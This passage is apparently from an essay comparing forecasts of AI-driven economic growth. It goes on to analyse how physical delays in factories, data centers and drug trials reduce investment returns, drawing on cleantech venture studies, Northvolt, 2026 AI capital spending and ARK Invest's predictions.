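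Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back. They think this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Forecasts and physical delay

Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 take opposite views of physical delay. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Physical delay holds back factories and robots for only a year or two after that, because superintelligent systems direct the construction and car factories convert to making robots, as they converted to making weapons in the Second World War. Output reaches about a million robots a month.

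In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to have large economic effects. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning methods into products and getting people to use them. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign whole buildings and retrain their workers. They also argue that AI has to learn some skills from real use, where mistakes are dangerous, so companies can gather experience only gradually. They expect AI's effects to eventually be about as large as those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

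The two forecasts therefore differ on whether intelligence can shorten physical delays. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence would plan projects so well that the usual lead times would no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the delay comes from outside the AI systems and would remain even then.

Numerical growth forecasts differ even more widely. Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* includes a forecast of 10% annual growth by 2035, which its speakers expect economists to find absurdly high and AI researchers absurdly low. Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the American economy grows by 15% a year. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

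| Forecast or scenario | Growth | Assumption about physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines take it over at about the historical pace |
| Jones, fast | 13% a year by 2040 | All machines improve like computers |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% a year by 2030 | No rapid advance in robots |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% a year by 2040 | General-purpose robots arrive around 2030 |
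| Binder | about 100% a year, undated | Robots do all of it |

The 15% from Korinek and colleagues is higher than the fast simulation's figure for 2040, even though it involves no new robots. They use a higher σ, and their model lets displaced workers move into physical jobs. The model stops at 2030, mainly because they expect robots to become too important to leave out after that.

The best evidence on what experts expect comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked about every occupation instead of every task, put the date at 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. Both questions were about when automation would be feasible, not when companies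 would adopt it, so the forecasts don't include the delay from building and installing machines.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about both the ability and the adoption of AI. The median answers imply that AI will raise output by about 8% by 2030, close to the middle scenario, but the respondents were members of the general public.

### Checking the predictions

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress in pure thought. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast said it would not be very surprising if AI solved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, within five years. AI helped prove it in November 2026. The surveyed researchers thought wiring a new house would be easier, and expected AI to be able to do it in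 about 17 years. Electricians still do that work, so Jones and Tonetti's choice of rewiring as a lasting human task looks better than the survey's ranking.

Forecasts of computing power have done well. *AI 2027* predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025. That implies about 18 million by the end of the year, and Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then. This part of the scenario extrapolated an existing trend in chip production. It is too early to test the scenario's boldest claims, that AI will take over research in 2027 and that robots will multiply after that. *AI as Normal Technology* is harder to prove wrong because it gives few dates.

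Predictions about jobs and vehicles have mostly come true late. In his slides, Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recommended in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they are paid more, because their work involves more than reading scans. Jones also notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race, and Waymo's record is consistent with that slow progress.

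Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and reported no decisive evidence of it as of 1 July 2026. This is consistent with the slow simulation, in which growth is still close to 2% in the 2020s. The fast simulation is already wrong about the early 2020s, because it starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, about twice the long-run American trend. An explosion of that kind would have to start later than the simulation assumes.

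## What physical delay does to investment returns

An investor who turns $1 million into $10 million in five years earns about 58% a year. If the same gain takes twelve years, because a factory opens late or a drug has to pass three phases of trials, the investor earns about 21% a year. These figures are internal rates of return, meaning the yearly rate of growth that turns the money invested into the money received. With one payment in and one payment out, the rate is

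M^(1/t) − 1

where M is the number of times the money multiplies and t is the number of years.

| Gain | Over 5 years | Over 8 years | Over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 10-fold | 58% | 33% | 21% |
| 30-fold | 97% | 53% | 33% |

A 30-fold gain over twelve years gives about the same annual return as a 10-fold gain over eight years. An investor would need a roughly 250-fold gain to earn 58% a year for twelve years.

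### Chips that wait for power

Chips lose value even when they have no power to run. If a company buys $30 billion worth and writes them off evenly over five years, the chips lose $500 million in value for each month they sit unpowered. Google assumes a longer life of six years for its servers and networking equipment, according to an earnings call quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). On that schedule, the loss would be about $417 million a month.

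The loss in the first year is probably nearer $10 billion than $6 billion, because the same computing power has been getting about a third cheaper each year. Firms usually start depreciating equipment only when it is ready to use, so the company's accounts may not show any of this loss straight away.

Suppose the $30 billion of chips would bring in $9 billion a year after running costs for five years, a return of about 15% a year. If the chips start a year late but still work for five years, the return falls to 11%. If newer chips make them worthless on the original date, the owner loses a year of income and the return falls to about 5%, a third of what it would have been without the delay.

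### Dilution and late answers

Young companies raise money in rounds, selling new shares each time. If each round gives its buyers a fifth of the company, an investor who starts with 20% and buys no more shares will own about 10% after three rounds and about 5% after six. Selling the company for $200 million would then pay that investor about $20 million after three rounds or $10 million after six.

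Dilution does no harm when each funding round adds more value than it costs, since a small share of a large company can be worth more than a large share of a small one. It hurts when a company has to raise money again to finish the factory it promised in the last round. Ventures that build physical things are more likely to face this than software ventures.

It also takes longer, and can cost far more, to find out whether a physical project works. Suppose one idea in ten succeeds. If it costs $5 million to find out whether a program will sell, finding a winner costs $50 million on average. If the only real test is to build a $200 million factory, finding a winner costs $2 billion on average, and the winner has to be worth forty times as much to cover the failures.

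Venture capital funds, which specialise in risky young companies, are badly suited to long physical delays. A typical fund lasts ten years and spends the first five investing and the rest selling its stakes. A material that takes eight years to get from a computer prediction to a qualified product would use up most of that time, even if the fund backed it on the first day.

### The first clean-technology boom

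Between 2006 and 2011, venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into clean-technology companies and lost over half of it. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, compared these companies with software and medical companies that raised their first major funding round (the A-round) in the same years. They took most of their data from Crunchbase, a business database, and followed the companies until the end of 2014.

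More than 90% of the clean-technology companies funded after 2007 failed to return the money that A-round investors had put in. Those funded in 2010 had an internal rate of return of 45%, but only because they included Nest, a maker of software-controlled thermostats that Google bought for $3.2 billion. Without Nest, the return was −23%.

| Type of clean-technology company | Returned to A-round investors per dollar |
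|---|---|
| Software | about $3.50 |
| Financing and building projects with proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other services | $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

Picking the best companies would have helped, but less than in software. The ten software companies with the largest exits (sales or stock market listings) returned 11.6 times the money invested in their A rounds, compared with 8.6 times for the ten best in clean technology and 4.2 times for the ten best medical companies. The medical companies still brought in more dollars because investors had put more into them.

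Gaddy and colleagues blame poor returns on four features of companies that develop new science. These companies tied up money for longer than investors wanted, needed expensive factories before the technology was ready, sold into commodity markets with thin margins, and found few large companies willing to acquire them. Investors could spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning whether a product could succeed, about ten times the cost of a comparable software experiment.

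The factories were especially risky because competitors kept improving during construction. Solyndra, which made cylindrical solar tubes, went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving about $500 million in federal loan guarantees, as cheap silicon panels from China flooded the market. If a rival's costs fall by 15% a year, as the cost of solar power did in the 2010s, a factory that takes four years to build will open to a price about half what it was when construction began, and has to beat it.

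The study had to guess many of the outcomes because about 90% of the companies that received venture money in the period had neither exited nor closed. It left out those that had raised money in the past three years and counted the rest as worthless. It used three years because more than 80% of companies that exited or raised another round did so within that time. The same rule applies to every sector, but it is more likely to write off a company that will eventually succeed if that company is slow to develop. The study also assumed that A-round investors owned 12% of each company at exit.

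But some of the apparent successes went badly for later investors. KiOR, which turned waste plant matter into fuel, listed on the stock market in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Shares in Amyris, which engineered microbes to make diesel from sugarcane, first sold for over $17 and had lost more than 90% of their value by 2016. The study measures an early investor's return at the listing price, so it doesn't include these later losses.

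### Capital needs or weak demand?

Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022) think the first explanation gives too much weight to money and time. In *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, they used Crunchbase data on 149,358 American companies founded between 2000 and 2020 to measure how much more likely a company was to exit if it had raised an A-round.

| Sector | Average raised between A-round and exit | Advantage, founded 2003–2009 | Advantage, founded 2010–2016 |
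|---|---|---|---|
| Software and other information technology | $50 million | 42 points | 36 points |
| Biotechnology | $80 million | 21 points | 36 points |
| Digital clean energy | $50 million | 44 points | 12 points (may be chance) |
| Other clean energy | $94 million | 11 points | 3 points (may be chance) |

The table is evidence against the idea that a shortage of capital was holding clean energy back. In a shortage, investors could choose only the most promising companies, and those companies should do far better than the rest, but the table shows the opposite. Digital energy companies also stopped outperforming other energy companies after the bust, although they needed no more capital than ordinary software firms. This contradicts the earlier finding that software was the safe way to invest in clean energy. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017), the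 journal version of the first study, had also helped to popularise that finding.

Van den Heuvel and Popp tested the effect of demand by comparing clean energy investment before and after an unexpected election result. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which made it very hard for Democrats to pass a national carbon market. Clean energy's share of A-rounds fell from 4.9% in the nine months before the election to 3.7% in the nine months after. Companies that had raised their A-round in the six months before the election were about 42 percentage points less likely to raise another round than those funded just after, allowing for changes in information technology. The researchers conclude that investors had expected strong demand and became choosier when they stopped expecting it.

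That test covers only about 35 clean energy companies, and with a nine-month window the 42-point gap shrinks to 25 and could be due to chance. It is decent evidence that demand matters, but it does little to show that capital needs don't. The comparison of exit rates suggests that investors weren't passing up easy profits, but it doesn't rule out capital needs either, because a company that uses a lot of money and repays it late is a bad investment however plentiful money is. The capital figures also leave out companies that never exited, such as any that ran out of money halfway through building a factory.

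Although their conclusions differ, both studies find that clean energy companies struggle to earn enormous profits, because a unit of solar electricity is worth no more to most buyers than a unit from coal. Van den Heuvel and Popp found that the best clean energy investment returned 56 times the money invested in its A round, while Uber returned 781 times.

Biotechnology is the most useful comparison because it is also slow and expensive. A patent protects a successful drug from cheap copies for years, and large drug companies buy start-ups after a good trial result, long before approval, so Series A investors can sell before development is finished. Slow physical work seems to reduce returns most when nobody will buy the company before the work is done and nothing protects its prices afterwards.

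### Zymergen, Northvolt and two survivors

Zymergen, a Californian company that used robots and machine learning to engineer microbes, told investors it could launch new materials in half the time and at a tenth of the cost of a traditional chemicals company. It raised about $500 million in a stock market listing in April 2021, mainly on the promise of a transparent film for folding phone screens. In August it announced that customers were having trouble fitting the film into their manufacturing processes and that it expected no product revenue that year. Its shares fell by about three-quarters in a day. Faster design had not shortened the time phone makers needed to adopt the material. The market was also smaller than Zymergen had claimed, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $30 million to settle charges that it had misled investors.

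Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, raised about $15 billion in shares, loans and public support, and aimed to make 150 gigawatt-hours of cells a year by 2030. Its first large factory, designed to make 16 gigawatt-hours a year, made less than 1% of that in 2023. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025.

Battery factories are hard to start because small failure rates at each step compound. If a cell passes through 20 steps and each works 97% of the time, only 54% of cells are good. At 99.5% per step, 90% are good. Engineers mostly have to find the faults on the production line, while the company pays for the building, the staff and the wasted materials. Weaker demand for electric cars in Europe and cheap Chinese cells worsened Northvolt's position.

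Tesla also built cars and battery packs, and its early investors did extremely well. Gaddy and colleagues left it out of their main results because its A-round was in 2004, but they calculate that Elon Musk's $6.5 million investment in that round had grown 34-fold by the 2010 stock market listing, or about 80% a year after dilution. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, failed to reach orbit in its first three attempts. The fourth succeeded in September 2008, when the company had almost run out of money, and NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract that December.

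Comparing winners with losers is a poor way to learn why companies succeed, because the cases are chosen by outcome. In August 2008, an analyst could have cited SpaceX as a clear example of a software entrepreneur defeated by physical constraints. Tesla was short of money that year too, and it later received a federal loan of $465 million, much like Solyndra's. All these companies had ambitious targets, missed deadlines and public support, so none of those features predicts which will succeed. The studies of the clean-technology boom are better evidence because they include hundreds of companies that are now forgotten.

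### AI spending in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Third-quarter results |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | Free cash flow of −$42 billion over the past year |
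| Google | $195–205 billion | Cloud revenue more than doubled; free cash flow of −$9 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Revenue from Azure, its cloud service, up 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Negative free cash flow in the quarter |

Free cash flow is the money left after running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. A fast-growing company pays for a data center years before collecting most of the revenue, so its cash flow can be negative whether its investments are good or bad. We therefore can't yet judge these investments by cash flow.

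Revenue is better evidence, and it is strong. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Anthropic's revenue has also grown several-fold in a year. But AI developers buy much of this computing with investors' money, and some of those investors are the cloud companies themselves. That revenue shows that people expect AI to be profitable, but it doesn't show that customers pay enough to make it so. Meta says its Muse model is very expensive to run, but it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once revenue grows.

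The companies will carry the expense of this spending for years. About 65% of Google's recent investment in technical infrastructure went on equipment with a six-year life. If the other companies divide their spending in roughly the same way, 2026's purchases alone will cost them nearly $80 billion a year in depreciation, not counting buildings, staff or electricity.

Microsoft has already cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. The delay lowers spending this year but also postpones revenue from customers waiting for that capacity. Its effect on share prices is harder to interpret. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion of market value in one day after reporting its results, but investors seemed more worried about slower growth in search advertising than about the data centers.

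### Borrowing against a construction schedule

Debt makes delay riskier because interest is due whether or not the chips are running. At an illustrative interest rate of 6%, a company that borrowed the whole $30 billion for its chips would pay $150 million a month in interest, on top of the $500 million in value the chips lose each month.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, but much of that isn't borrowed money because the commitments include future leases and purchases.

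Meta has agreed to put up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of its new data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and outside investors provide the rest. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. The investors have to wait two or three years for their first rent, and longer if construction runs late.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the maker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank also says uncertainty about how fast companies can build data centers, and how much they will earn, has made asset prices more volatile. It warns about how losses would spread if they occurred, but it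 does not forecast that AI investment will lose money, and it credits that investment with supporting global growth.

### $5 billion before the first trial

Investors in the largest AI investment in medicine face an even longer wait. Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026 at an estimated value of $50 billion. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) reports that the company has raised more than $7.7 billion since 2021 and has not yet put a drug candidate into clinical trials.

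If Isomorphic's first drug enters trials in 2027 and takes the median 8.3 years, it will reach patients in about 2035. An investor who wants 20% a year over the nine years to 2035 needs the company to be worth about $260 billion by then, or more if it dilutes them by selling new shares. Isomorphic can earn money sooner from its partnerships with Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Eli Lilly. Its investors could also make a lot of money before anyone knows whether the drugs work, by selling their shares to somebody more optimistic. The funding round is no evidence of how the drugs will perform in patients, though it is good evidence of what investors expect from AI.

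### Profits from scarcity

Companies that already own a scarce asset benefit from delays that hurt the companies waiting for it. A new memory factory takes years to build, so supply hardly changes for a while, however much buyers offer. Suppose buyers want 20% more memory at the current price than factories can make, and each 1% rise in price reduces the amount they want by 0.5%. The price then has to rise by about 44% before demand matches supply. A chip that cost $80 to make and sold for $100 would then sell for $144, raising the profit on it from $20 to $64.

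Prices can rise even further for an input that accounts for a small part of a large project's cost. A big transformer costs a few million dollars, so a company that loses $500 million for every month its chips stand idle would pay several times the usual price to get the transformer a month sooner. The same applies to gas turbines and places in the queue for a grid connection.

One example is Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner that came out of bankruptcy in January 2024 with large grid connections that AI companies wanted. In July 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for it, but Core Scientific's shareholders turned the offer down because they thought the company was worth more. Its value came mostly from its grid connections, because a rival could buy better computers than its mining machines in months but would need much longer to get the connections.

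In *Energy and Minerals*, the venture investor Carl Choi calls such inputs "tollbooths" and argues that energy and minerals will produce trillion-dollar opportunities, as earlier bottlenecks did. The article promotes a fund that invests in energy and minerals, and its account of past bottlenecks is selective. One of its three examples is Scale AI, which prepares training data and was worth about $29 billion when Meta bought nearly half of it in 2025.

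High profits during a shortage fund the factories that end it. Memory makers expanded during the boom of 2021 and lost billions of dollars in 2023, when demand fell just as the new supply arrived. Turbine makers went through a similar collapse after 2001, which helps explain why they have been slow to expand this time. A long lead time therefore increases both the profits in good years and the losses in bad ones. Investors who buy after a shortage is widely known pay a price that already reflects it, so they profit only if the shortage lasts longer than others expect.

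### Forecasts built on convergence

Some investors expect technological convergence to overcome these delays, with advances in one technology raising the value of others. Oliver Hsu of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Frontier Systems for the Physical World* (2026) that robots, automated laboratories and new ways of controlling computers will each produce data that improve the others. Hsu concedes that reliability is still the bottleneck for robots, since a machine that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a ten-step job only 60% of the time. Andreessen Horowitz would profit if the argument is right, and it took part in Isomorphic's latest funding round.

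The boldest forecasts come from ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's investment company. Its *Big Ideas Great Acceleration* describes AI as the "central dynamo" that speeds up the company's other chosen technologies. *ARK Invest — Big Ideas 2026* (2026), a set of unofficial notes on its yearly report, says that an index of how strongly these technologies reinforce each other rose 35% in 2025. ARK designed the index, and a rise in it isn't evidence that investors earned anything.

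Several of the forecasts are specific enough to compare with results.

| ARK forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Large cloud companies spend over $500 billion in 2026 | Four of them plan $720–740 billion |
| Innovative technologies worth $200 trillion by 2030 (made in 2023) | Perhaps $30 trillion at the start of 2026 |
| Global growth of 7.3% a year by 2030 | Not due; the standard forecast is about 3% |
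| Tesla shares at $3,000 in 2025 (made in 2021) | About $1,350 on the same basis |

The spending forecast was right, and too cautious. It concerned how much companies would invest, though, and says little about what they will earn.

Fortune (2023) reported the $200 trillion forecast, which started from $13 trillion and required growth of about 40% a year. The $30 trillion in the table is a rough estimate, based on ARK's figure of 20% for innovation's share of global stock market value and a total of about $150 trillion. It implies growth of about 32% a year since 2022, which is very fast but below the 40% required. Reaching $200 trillion by 2030 would now take about 46% a year. Krasnova also reports the forecast of 7.3% economic growth, more than twice the world economy's current rate.

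The Tesla forecast is the best test of convergence, because it depended on batteries, AI and cars combining in a driverless taxi service. ARK's pessimistic case for 2025 was $1,500 a share, and Tesla's share price, adjusted for a split, ended the year below that. Anyone who bought when ARK published the forecast still roughly doubled their money, a return of about 16% a year. They would have earned nearly 40% a year if the shares had reached ARK's main forecast.

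ARK's funds have been an uneven way to invest in these ideas. The main fund fell by about 80% between February 2021 and the end of 2022. It later recovered part of the loss, but many of its investors had bought near the peak.

ARK relies heavily on Wright's law, under which costs fall as production grows. The law is good for forecasting costs, but competition can force companies to pass all the savings on to customers. Solar power shows how badly this can turn out for shareholders. Q-Cells, SunPower and Suntech all went public in late 2005, just before solar panels became one of the fastest-growing technologies in the world. Costs fell even faster than most experts expected, and all three companies eventually became insolvent.
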